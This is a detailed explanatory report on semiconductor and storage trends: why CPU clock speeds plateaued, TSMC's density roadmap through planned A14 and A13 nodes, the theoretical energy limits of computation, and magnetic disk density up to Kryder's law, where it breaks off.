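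Manufacturing and design contributed almost equally to performance. Design and software together had improved it a hundredfold since Intel's 80386 of 1985, which, with a similar gain from manufacturing, implies a total of around 10,000-fold. The estimate leaves out wire delays, which makes the old designs look faster than they were and so understates progress in design. It also counts compiler improvements as design progress, which overstates it. Libquantum scores rose 18-fold on one unchanged Intel design, though that adds only 27 percent to the overall SPEC score. Neither error seems large enough to overturn the roughly even split.

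The database also shows that Dennard's rule never described real CPUs well. Until the 600-nanometre node, manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts because other chips in the computer used it and power was not yet a problem. They then moved to 3.3 volts. Between the 600- and 130-nanometre nodes, voltage fell only with the square root of feature size. Manufacturers accepted the extra heat in exchange for faster gates and more tolerance of electrical noise. According to the table above, this slower voltage reduction alone raises heat per area by 40 percent a generation.

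Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and frequency rose 200-fold. The change in power per area should therefore have been

16² × (1/16) × (1/4²) × 200 = 200

where the first factor is the number of transistors per area and the second is their capacitance. With perfect Dennard scaling, both voltage and frequency would have changed 16-fold, and the result would have been 1. The shortfall in voltage accounts for a factor of (16/4)², or 16, and the excess in frequency for 200/16, or 12.5. The National Research Council committee put most of the blame on clock frequency, but on these figures voltage mattered at least as much.

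Power per area actually rose 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. *CPU DB* credits savings in circuit design with limiting the rise. One example is clock gating, which stops the clock signal in idle parts of the chip. In a separate comparison with a scaled-up 80386, the paper puts these savings at about eightfold. It also reports that the savings had stopped growing, which was a bad sign because voltage had almost stopped falling too.

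### Deep pipelines and their end

Faster gates explain only part of that 200-fold rise in frequency. *CPU DB* estimates that if clock rates had risen only as much as gate speed, processors would have run at about 500 MHz in 2012.

The rest came from pipelining. A pipelined core splits the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and each stage passes on its result at every tick of the clock. The slowest stage sets the length of the cycle, so designers can make the clock tick faster with the same transistors by splitting the work into more, shorter stages. The 80386 had two stages, while the last major version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. According to the National Research Council committee, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 standard inverter delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 in 2003 and 2004.

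Dividing the pipeline into more, shorter stages gave smaller and smaller speed gains. Passing results from one stage to the next takes a fixed amount of time in each cycle, however short the stage is. When a core guesses a branch wrongly, it discards the instructions it has already started, and a longer pipeline contains more of them. Power use kept growing, though, because more circuits switched more often. Very short cycles may still have been best for speed alone, but they wasted energy, which had become the limiting factor.

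Designers went back to shorter pipelines that do more work per stage. *CPU DB* shows that gates kept getting faster, but at first this only offset the extra work per stage. Part of the stall after 2004 was therefore a one-time effect of abandoning an extreme design, matched by the one-time jump in work per cycle between the Pentium 4 and the Core 2 Duo. Frequency still grew slowly afterwards because voltage was no longer falling, so a faster clock meant proportionally more heat.

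### From one fast core to many

More elaborate cores used energy badly even apart from the clock. The National Research Council committee cites a study of Intel processors from the i486 to the Pentium 4 which removed the effect of manufacturing. Built in the same technology, the Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast as the i486 but would use 23 times the power, so each instruction costs about 4 times the energy. Across the processors in the study,

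power ∝ performance^1.73

The same relation makes several slower cores attractive. A core with half the performance needs 0.5^1.73, or 30 percent, of the power. Three such cores use 90 percent of the original core's power and have 1.5 times its throughput, if the software can keep all three busy.

In the National Research Council data, which run to 2010, clock frequency and chip power both rise exponentially and then level off. No processor uses more than about 130 watts, which the committee called the physical limit of air cooling. The committee concluded that within a decade, power would limit even machines with many processors.

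The committee expected the gains from adding simpler cores to run out too. Designers can cut energy per instruction to about a tenth of what the fastest single cores use, but beyond that, simpler cores lose performance faster than they save energy. The committee preferred specialised hardware. Chips built for one application did about 1,000 times as much work per unit of energy as general-purpose processors made with similar manufacturing technology. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that a planned climate supercomputer would need 2.5 megawatts with custom chips and 179 megawatts with AMD's general-purpose ones. The obstacle was that each chip cost $20 million to $50 million to design, which few markets could repay.

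### What GPU specifications add

GPUs are a useful comparison because they are subject to the same physical limits as CPUs but are designed differently. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) compiles specifications for 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA had released since 2000. Intel had stopped publishing transistor counts and chip areas, so the analysis of density and heat covers only GPUs made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

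GPU clocks tripled, from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, while CPU clocks barely changed. GPUs had room to speed up because they started far below the frequencies that caused problems for CPUs. The fastest GPUs drew about 150 watts at the start of the period and about 300 by the early 2010s, after which their power levelled off as it approached the limit of air or water cooling. The 130-watt CPU limit of 2011 therefore came more from the size of chip and cooler that buyers would accept than from physics.

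Sun and colleagues found that power per square millimetre had stayed within a narrow range across most process nodes, and concluded that Dennard scaling had generally held until the 7-nanometre node. This seems to contradict the evidence on voltage, but one would also expect constant power per area if Dennard scaling had failed and designers were holding every chip to the limit of its cooler. Sun and colleagues credit an increasing share of the result to design techniques, such as clock gating and lowering voltage and frequency when the load is light. They also used each product's thermal design power, which the manufacturer sets, rather than measured consumption. At 7 nanometres, power per area was higher than in 98 percent of earlier products, though only eight 7-nanometre GPUs existed.

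Energy efficiency, measured in arithmetic operations per second per watt, doubled every three to four years (19 to 26 percent a year), while transistor counts doubled about every two years. The number of transistors on a chip with a fixed power budget can therefore grow faster than the chip's ability to power them.

### The series up to 2026

| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure | What happened |
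|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 5 V (1985) | about 1.25 V (mid-2000s) | Nearly stopped falling |
| Highest CPU clock | 4.7 GHz (2007) | 6.0 GHz (2023) | Nearly stopped: 1.5% a year |
| Power per chip | about 130 W (CPUs, 2010) | about 300 W (GPUs, 2019) | Levelled off, at a higher level for GPUs |
| Cores per CPU | 1 (2004) | 96 (2023) | Continued |
| Transistors per chip | 2,300 (1971) | 54 billion (2020) | Continued: doubling every two years |
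| Logic density | 1.6-fold gain (5 nm to 3 nm) | 1.2-fold gain (3 nm to 2 nm) | Slowed |

The 4.7 GHz chip is IBM's Power 6, which the National Research Council committee suspected was an exception. Sixteen years later, Intel's Core i9-14900K reached 6.0 GHz, only 28 percent higher. Even that overstates the gain, since processors usually reach their peak frequency only when most of their cores are idle. At the 1990s growth rate of almost 40 percent a year, clock rates would have risen more than 200-fold over the same period.

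Transistor counts show no such break. In *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp found that they were still growing exponentially with AMD's Epyc, which has 19 billion. Jani (2021), in *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, traced the growth from 2,300 transistors in Intel's first microprocessor to 54 billion in an NVIDIA GPU. Measured from that first microprocessor, the Epyc and the GPU both give a doubling time of two years. However, the Epyc combines four pieces of silicon in one package, so its total depends on assembly as well as on finer manufacturing.

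Manufacturers used many of the extra transistors to add cores. In an earlier post, Rupp cautiously predicted that the number of cores would grow in proportion to the number of transistors. Intel's largest server chips had 18 cores at the time. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* mentions a 64-core AMD chip, and AMD's 2023 workstation processor has 96. Core counts have thus doubled every three to four years since the mid-2010s, more slowly than Rupp expected. Some of the transistors went into larger caches and more capable cores instead.

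Logic density, the number of transistors that fit in a given area of logic circuits, has slowed most clearly in the latest process nodes. The names of the nodes hide this. If "5 nm", "3 nm" and "2 nm" were real lengths, density would have risen 2.8-fold at the first step and 2.25-fold at the second. TSMC's own figures are much lower:

| Step | Volume production | Logic density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
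|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | 2022 (first 3 nm version) | about 1.6-fold | about +20% | over −30% |
| N3E to N2 | late 2025 | up to 1.2-fold | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 (planned) | over 1.2-fold | up to +15% | up to −30% |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 (planned) | about 1.06-fold | not stated | not stated |

The 3-nanometre figures come from TSMC's description of the process, and the N2 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*. TSMC (2025) announced the targets for A14, and TSMC (2026) announced those for A13, which saves 6 percent of area. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* that A14 remains on schedule, with trial production due in 2027. When density rises 1.2-fold per generation, doubling it takes almost four generations, compared with one under Moore's law. Whole chips gain less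 density than their logic does, because memory cells shrink even more slowly.

New processes also take time to reach customers. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 33 percent for 3-nanometre and 28 percent for 5-nanometre processes, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

With density rising slowly, manufacturers are finding other ways to improve chips. TSMC's A16 process moves the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. According to 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, A16 keeps the gate density of the 2-nanometre process but fits 8 to 10 percent more onto a chip, with volume production expected in the fourth quarter of 2026. Manufacturers also put more silicon in each package. TSMC already makes packages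 5.5 times as large as the biggest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For 2028 it plans packages 14 times that area, with room for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in about two years. By contrast, transistor count grew 16,000-fold in the 25 years after the 80386, and smaller transistors accounted for a factor of almost 4,000 of that growth.

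TSMC's figures also allow an estimate of how much faster clocks could become. If a designer uses all of A14's advantage for speed, the clock runs 15 percent faster, but the chip produces 20 percent more heat per square millimetre, because it has 20 percent more circuits in the same area and each uses as much power as before. If the designer keeps the old speed, each circuit uses 30 percent less power, so heat per square millimetre falls by 16 percent (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). Constant heat lies about halfway between these two cases, which suggests a clock roughly 7 percent faster. With two and a half to three years between generations, that is 2 to 3 percent a year, close to the rate at which CPU clocks have risen since 2003.

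## Theoretical limits: what could hold the plateau or break it

CPU designers ran into the limits on sequential speed in the 2000s. The limits on total computation, which matter for programs that split into independent pieces, are much further away. Chips could in principle do at least a hundred times as much work per unit of energy as they do now. Single-thread performance could therefore stay on its plateau for decades while total computing power keeps growing.

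### Guessing ahead in a sequential program

With clock frequency almost fixed, a core gets faster mainly by completing more instructions per cycle. To do this, it must look far ahead in the program to find enough instructions that do not depend on each other. Branches, the instructions that choose which part of the program comes next, make this harder because a core often learns a branch's outcome only several cycles after fetching it. Instead of waiting, the core guesses the outcome and carries on, which engineers call speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the work that relied on it is wasted.

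Hennessy and Patterson show how accurate the guesses have to be. Their example is a core with a 15-stage pipeline that starts four instructions per cycle, so it can have 60 instructions in progress. If a quarter of them are branches, the core relies on 15 guesses at once. When each guess is right with probability p, all 15 are right with probability p¹⁵. Keeping wasted work to 10 percent of the time therefore requires

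p = 0.9^(1/15) = 0.993

or 99.3 percent accuracy on every branch. Few general-purpose programs have branches that predictable. On an Intel Core i7 running SPEC's integer programs, an average of 19 percent of instructions turned out to be wasted. The share of wasted energy was higher still, because the core also uses energy to restore its earlier state.

The exact threshold depends on the assumptions. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, puts branches at about one instruction in ten for non-numerical programs. The same core would then have only six guesses outstanding, and 98.3 percent accuracy would be enough. The calculation also overstates the waste, since a core keeps the instructions that came before the wrongly guessed branch. Even with both corrections, if a designer doubles the number of instructions in progress, the error rate has to halve to keep the waste constant.

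### Pollack's rule

Designers can also spend more transistors on each core. Fred Pollack, an engineer at Intel, observed that the return on this diminishes:

performance ∝ √(area of the core)

By this rule, a core with twice the area is about 41 percent faster, and doubling the speed takes four times the area.

González traces the rule to the internal design of cores. To use a result immediately, a core needs direct wires from each arithmetic unit to all the others, and the number of these wires grows with the square of the number of units. The circuits that pick the next instructions to start search a larger pool as the core gets wider. Larger caches are slower because signals travel along longer wires. The number of instructions a core can start per cycle rose during the 1990s and then levelled off at around four. Nearly all processors in 2018 could start between two and eight.

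Pollack's rule is only an empirical regularity, but *CPU DB* supports it. After adjusting for differences in manufacturing, the Stanford researchers found that the performance of the processors in their database rose roughly with the square root of both area and transistor count.

The rule can be used to forecast core speed roughly. At TSMC's planned 1.2-fold gain in logic density per generation, a core of constant area would become faster by a factor of √1.2, or about 10 percent. That is 3 to 4 percent a year if a generation lasts two and a half to three years. Clocks that speed up by 2 to 3 percent a year raise the total to 5 to 7 percent a year. This is close to the recent pace of PC processors, so density and clock gains are enough to explain their slow improvement. A company can improve faster for a while by making its cores larger or designing them more cleverly, as Apple has done,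 but larger cores also use more power.

Pollack's rule, like the relation between power and performance, favours many small cores over one large one. Four cores that each have a quarter of a large core's area run at half its speed, so together they have twice its throughput.

### Amdahl's law with many cores

That doubling only helps if the software can keep all four cores busy, and Amdahl's law is strict even for programs that are almost entirely parallel. If just 1 percent of a program has to run in sequence, 64 cores give a speedup of

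1 / (0.01 + 0.99/64) = 39

If 1 percent of a program's work must run serially, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from 64 cores to about 39. Hennessy and Patterson, reading from a chart, give about 35. If all 64 cores draw power the whole time, 39 percent of the energy is wasted, or 45 percent by their figure. Doubling the number of cores to 128 raises the speedup only to 56, and no number of cores can raise it above 100.

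Amdahl's law limits how much extra processors can speed up a job of fixed size. When someone adds processors to run a larger job, such as training a bigger AI model, the parallel work grows but the sequential part may hardly grow. If so, the sequential part becomes a smaller share of the job, and the maximum speedup rises. Recalculating the same spreadsheet is a job of fixed size, so its limit stays the same.

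### The dark silicon forecast

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, combined these limits with the limit on power to forecast how fast multicore chips would improve until 2024. They also estimated how much of each chip would be "dark", or switched off for lack of power or parallel work.

Their model has three layers. The bottom layer describes how much faster and more efficient transistors become at each process node from 45 to 8 nanometres. It comes in two versions, one based on the semiconductor industry's roadmap and a more conservative one based on predictions by Shekhar Borkar of Intel. The middle layer consists of two curves, which give the smallest area and the lowest power at which a core can reach a given single-thread score. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues derived them from Intel and AMD chips made at 45 nanometres. The top layer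 adds cores to a chip until they fill 111 square millimetres or use 125 watts, or until doubling their number would bring less than 10 percent more speed. The researchers applied the model to 12 parallel programs, in which between 75 and 99.99 percent of the work could be split between cores.

| | Roadmap version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency at 8 nm, relative to 45 nm | 3.9-fold | 1.3-fold |
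| Year of the 8 nm node | 2024 | 2018 |
| Average speedup by then | 7.9-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Growth per year | 16% | 14% |

Doubling performance with each of the five generations would have produced a 32-fold speedup. In the version based on the roadmap, 21 percent of the chip is dark at 22 nanometres and more than half is dark at 8 nanometres.

Power was only part of the reason. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget as high as 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still sped up no more than tenfold, because they lacked parallel work for the extra cores. When they kept the budget at 125 watts and assumed that 99 percent of each program was parallel, most programs sped up only about 15-fold. They concluded that the multicore era might end as early as 2014, and that Moore's law could end within three to five years because nobody would pay for transistors that improved performance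 so little.

Neither happened, as core counts and transistor counts both kept rising. The model covers one program at a time, whereas a server can fill its cores with unrelated jobs. Its power budget was also too low for the chips that mattered most later, such as NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for AI that draws up to 700 watts. The paper's result for ray tracing, a graphics method that follows many rays of light independently, resembles what later happened with GPUs. The model's best chip for ray tracing had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent dark silicon, and AI training is similarly easy to split.

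The forecast was more accurate about transistors, at least in its conservative version. The roadmap implied that an Intel laptop chip of the time would run at 11.8 GHz if made at 8 nanometres. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues considered the roadmap far too optimistic, and even Intel's 6 GHz chip of 2023 reached only about half that frequency.

Designers did have to leave parts of their chips idle, but they found uses for them. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (Dangi, Bandara and colleagues, 2024) reports that modern systems on a chip contain tens of small accelerators, each of which gets power only when a program needs it. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) had argued from the start that large unpowered areas were not inevitable.

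### The least energy a computation can use

Power restricts both kinds of computing, so it matters how little energy a computation could need. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived a minimum for erasing one bit:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A bit can be in either of two states before the erasure and in only one afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow this loss of disorder unless disorder increases elsewhere, so the surroundings have to take up heat. Ordinary logic circuits erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, from which nobody can work out what both inputs were.

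Real chips use vastly more than this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical figures for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all digital chips:

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Holding a bit reliably (estimated minimum) | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 14 to 140 |
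| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Reliability explains only a small part of the gap. If the energy barrier holding a bit in place were as low as Landauer's bound, thermal motion would keep flipping it, so designers need a barrier 10 to 100 times higher. Most of the gap comes from moving charge. Even the most efficient gate in the table moves about 900 electrons at 0.7 volts, and the circuit then turns their energy into heat. Wires use more energy because they are long. Their capacitance on chips has been about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, so only a shorter wire or a lower voltage reduces the energy per bit.

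### How efficient ordinary chips could become

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI, estimated how far CMOS chips could close this gap. They split the energy of one arithmetic operation into a part for transistors and a part for wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × W × V²

Leakage is missing because the researchers found it negligible in modern transistors. They gave each quantity a range:

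| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q: energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's bound plus a margin for reliability |
| N: switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier of 300 transistors, a tenth of them active, plus overheads |
| c: wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | From a tenth of today's value up to today's value |
| L: length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistor gates |
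| W: wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one per switch |
| V: supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

Ho and colleagues then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, but on 16-bit numbers. The circuitry in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided their result by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴. That leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100.

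The estimate of the remaining gain has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The paper puts the doubling time of GPU efficiency at 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take 21 years, and efficiency would reach its limit in the mid-2040s.

One of the model's assumptions may make the estimated gain too low, and another may make it too high. The model assumes that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, but the energy needed to move data is only proportional to the number of bits. If the same were true of whole operations, the correct divisor would be 4 and the remaining gain would be more than 800-fold. However, the model includes only wires inside the arithmetic unit. At the estimated limit, a 16-bit operation would use 3.4 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules),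 while fetching a 16-bit number from today's DRAM takes about 80,000. A chip would have to use each number it fetched more than 20,000 times before memory stopped accounting for most of its energy use. Without much better memory, real chips will fall well short of the limit.

The estimate also applies only to chips that resemble today's. Ho and colleagues assumed digital circuits that represent bits with electric charge, lose the energy of that charge as heat, and keep memory separate from logic. They excluded optical connections and engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes.

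Little of this potential would help a sequential program. In theory, a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but Ho and colleagues considered that unrealistic for complex circuits. Studies of actual circuits found that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts. Charging a wire to 0.2 volts instead of 0.7 takes a twelfth of the energy, but transistors switch much more slowly. An AI company can make up for slow transistors by running more of them in parallel, but that doesn't help someone who needs a fast single core.

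### Technologies that could restart growth

| Technology | What it mainly raises | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistors | Efficiency and density, clock rate slightly | In volume production |
| Backside power delivery | Efficiency and density, clock rate slightly | Intel ships it; TSMC plans production by the end of the year |
| 3D stacking | Density; efficiency through shorter wires | Common for memory, limited for logic |
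| Cooled chips | Clock rate | No mainstream products |
| Low-voltage switches | Efficiency, and clock rate where heat is the limit | Research |
| Optical computing | Efficiency of communication; switching speed in theory | Links are advancing slowly; optical processors are speculative |
| Reversible computing | Efficiency, at the expense of clock rate | Research |

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel that carries current, whereas in the earlier FinFET design it covers only three sides. This gives the gate better control of the channel, which reduces leakage and lets designers make the transistor shorter or lower its voltage. The move from flat transistors to FinFETs reduced leakage far more. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a chip with 80 billion flat transistors could leak 520 watts, and one with the same number of FinFETs about 0.01 watts. Gate-all-around transistors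 cannot match that reduction because so little leakage is left to remove. TSMC introduced them with its N2 process, whose modest gain in speed already includes their benefit. Its A14 process will also use them and is developing faster than N2 did at the same stage, according to *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026).

TSMC's A16 process uses backside power delivery, with power wires on the back of the chip that connect directly to each transistor. 황 reports that A16 chips will run 8 to 10 percent faster than chips made with an improved version of N2 at the same power, or use 15 to 20 percent less power at the same speed. Chip designers may have to rework their circuits to use the technique, according to 李 in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, though TSMC has tried to keep the front of the chip almost unchanged. Intel is already shipping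 chips with backside power on its 18A process, as Sean (2026) explains in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*. Samsung is investing in it too, as Fan (2026) reports in *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm*. But a manufacturer can make this change only once, and at the growth rates of the 1990s, a 10 percent gain in speed took about three months.

Stacking layers of transistors raises density without shrinking anything, and it shortens the wires between circuits. According to Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), two-layer processors came out in 2021 and fit 40 percent more transistors into the same area. Heat makes stacking difficult, because two layers of logic at full power produce twice as much heat per square millimetre as one, and the lower layer has to lose its heat through the upper one. Memory chips produce less heat, but Constantin reported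 that even memory stacks might be limited to 12 layers. Stacking is therefore a poor way to raise clock rates, and it works best when most of the transistors are idle at any moment.

Cooling makes transistors switch more sharply. In an ideal transistor at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, changing the threshold voltage by 15 millivolts changes leakage tenfold, compared with 60 millivolts at room temperature. This could let designers lower the voltage or raise the clock speed. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 77 kelvin to room temperature, so each joule the chip uses requires 3.9 joules in total. Halving the voltage cuts switching energy to a quarter, which barely offsets the work of a perfect refrigerator, and real refrigerators need several times as much work. Cooling could still suit buyers who will pay very high prices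 for sequential speed.

A new kind of switch could have the same effect at room temperature. The limit of 60 millivolts applies to transistors in which electrons climb over an energy barrier. In tunnelling transistors, electrons pass through the barrier instead, and other designs use ferroelectric materials to amplify the effect of the gate voltage. A switch that worked at half the usual voltage would need a quarter of the energy, so if it were fast enough, the clock could run up to four times as fast for the same heat. Of all the candidates, such a switch would most directly remove the cause of the plateau. So far, tunnelling transistors have tended to carry too little current to be fast, and no manufacturer has announced a process that would replace ordinary transistors with either type.

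Constantin describes an optical switch from IBM that switches 1,000 times faster than a transistor. But the channels that guide the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so optical circuits cannot be dense. The speed of light is also an obstacle. At the H100's clock frequency of 1.83 GHz, light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. At 1,000 times that frequency, it would travel 0.16 millimetres, and a signal would need about 170 cycles to cross a chip the size of the H100. A core could benefit from such a clock only if it were tiny and rarely needed data from elsewhere. Optical links between chips are more practical, since they save energy when data travels far.

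Reversible computing would avoid Landauer's bound by never erasing information. Related circuits, called adiabatic circuits, recover most of the charge's energy instead of turning it into heat, but they have to move the charge slowly. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to about a tenth. Both kinds of circuit would therefore make each core slower, and would suit only work that can be spread over very many cores. Ho and colleagues left both out of their estimate because they are very hard to build with CMOS.

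### How much further transistors can shrink

Veedrac, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, made an optimistic case in 2021. The industry's roadmap at the time implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, roughly 20 times the density of NVIDIA's GPUs. Veedrac imagined a stack of 100 such layers, each 40 micrometres thick. Flash memory chips already had 144 layers. A block of 30 by 30 by 4 millimetres would hold about 100 trillion transistors. Each transistor would still take up some two billion atoms, so there would be plenty of physical room for further progress.

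The comparison with flash is weak because very few of a flash chip's cells are active at once. If every layer in Veedrac's block produced as much heat per area as an H100, the block would give off 77 kilowatts from less than four cubic centimetres. Veedrac expected liquid channels inside the stack to carry the heat away. Engineers have demonstrated such channels, but not at anything like this density. In *the pace of progress 4 years later*, Veedrac still considered stacking too speculative to judge and noted that the roadmap had moved one of its targets from 2028 to 2033.

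Constantin made the pessimistic case in 2023, predicting that by 2030 manufacturers would reach a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, below which heat alone would switch silicon transistors on and off at random. The head of the industry's roadmap project predicted that lithography, which prints circuits with light, would reach its limits around 2029.

The date for gate length to reach its limit looks too early. Constantin's own footnote gives the real gate length at the 3-nanometre node as 16 to 18 nanometres, three to four times the limit. If the rest of the circuit shrank in proportion, density could still rise at least tenfold, which would take more than 12 generations at TSMC's current pace. The more immediate obstacles are cost and the difficulty of printing and wiring smaller circuits. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used, the spacing between gates shrinks only from 48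 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

Constantin also argued that slow memory would hold back AI, because the computation used to train a model could grow only threefold by 2030 without training runs spending more and more of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, which means it triples in about eight months. Memory does leave chips idle part of the time, but each chip a company adds comes with its own memory.

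Sequential speed remains a problem even if Veedrac is right about density. Veedrac acknowledged that there is no simple way to turn more transistors into a faster core. By Pollack's rule, a core with 100 times as many transistors would be only ten times as fast, and its designer would still have to find a way to power and cool it.

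## Shipments and prices of storage: disks, tape, flash and memory chips

Heat limits a CPU because its transistors switch constantly, whereas stored data stays unchanged most of the time. Manufacturers could therefore keep packing bits more tightly after CPU clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. Each storage medium has its own physical limits, which took effect at different times.

| Medium | How it holds a bit | What makes denser storage hard |
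|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | Direction of magnetization in a patch of metal grains on a spinning platter | Small grains lose their data to heat, or resist writing |
| Tape | The same, on a long plastic ribbon | The same physics, but with far larger bits; keeping the head on narrow tracks |
| Flash | Electrons trapped inside a transistor | Too few electrons per cell; the cost of adding layers |
| DRAM (main memory) | Charge on a tiny capacitor, behind one transistor | The capacitor must hold enough charge in a shrinking space |
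| SRAM (CPU caches) | A loop of transistors, usually six, that settles in one of two states | Six transistors per bit; tiny transistors differ too much from each other |

### Why small magnetic bits are hard to keep

A hard disk drive contains a stack of platters, each with a thin magnetic coating made of separate metal grains. A bit is a small patch of grains magnetized in the same direction. A head flying just above the surface writes the patch with a magnetic field and reads it with a sensor.

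Each bit needs several grains because individual grains vary. Plumer, van Ek and Cain (2012) write in *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* that the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of grains per bit. To make bits smaller without adding noise, manufacturers have to shrink the grains.

A grain keeps its direction because reversing it takes energy. The energy barrier is K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K, the anisotropy, measures how strongly the material resists reversal. Thermal motion sometimes supplies enough energy to flip a grain, and the average time before this happens is

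time = (1/f₀) × e^(KV/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature (about 340 kelvin in a running drive) and f₀ is between 10⁹ and 10¹² per second. Plumer and colleagues put the safe minimum for KV/kT at about 60. With the highest value of f₀, an average grain then lasts 3.6 million years, which leaves a margin for grains that are smaller than average. At a ratio of 40 it lasts less than three days. Since volume falls with the cube of the diameter, making a grain 13 percent narrower is enough to bring the ratio from 60 down to 40.

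Manufacturers can compensate with a material of higher anisotropy, but then the head needs a stronger field to write. Head makers raised the magnetization of their materials from 1.0 tesla to 2.4 tesla during the 1990s, and have since found no usable material with a higher value. No ordinary recording material combines small grains for a clear signal, a high energy barrier to preserve the data, and a low barrier to make writing possible, a conflict engineers call the trilemma of magnetic recording.

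*The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (Stamps, Breitkreutz and colleagues, 2014) includes a chapter by Jan-Ulrich Thiele of the disk maker Seagate on how the industry coped with thermal instability. The problem first became noticeable at 35 gigabits per square inch, with grains just under 10 nanometres wide. Density then rose another 20-fold with grains of the same size. Manufacturers made the grains more uniform and, from 2005, magnetized them at right angles to the surface, which allows a stronger writing field. Over the whole history of the disk, they also cut the number of grains per bit from thousands to about 20 and lowered the head from tens of micrometres above the platter to 1 or 2 nanometres. That gap is only a few atoms wide, so little was left to gain from these methods. Thiele reported that they were widely expected to reach their limit at about 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per square inch.

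Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) eases the trilemma by lowering the barrier only during writing. The platter is coated with iron and platinum, whose anisotropy is too high for an ordinary head to write to. A laser in the head heats a spot less than 50 nanometres wide to around 500 °C, which almost eliminates the spot's resistance to reversal. The head sets the direction, and the data becomes stable as the spot cools and regains its anisotropy, as *Electrically controlled Heat Assisted Magnetic Recording in Intercalated 2D Magnets* (2026) explains. Thiele thought grains of 3 to 4 nanometres and densities of up to 5 terabits per square inch were feasible. The difficulty was building a light-focusing element and a platter surface that could survive years of such heating.

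### Kryder's law and its end

IBM's first disk drive, the refrigerator-sized RAMAC of 1956, stored 4.4 megabytes on 50 platters, at a density of 2,000 bits per square inch. By 2005, disk density was above 100 billion bits per square inch. That year, Scientific American profiled Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer, in *Kryder's Law*. The title named the observation that disk density was growing exponentially, and faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

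| Period | Density per square inch | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1990 | 2 kilobits to about 100 megabits | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 1990–2005 | about 100 megabits to 110 gigabits | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Under four years to about 2010 | 130 to 520 gigabits | over 41% | under 2 years |
| 2012–2025 | about 740 to 2,130 gigabits | 8.5% | 8.5 years |

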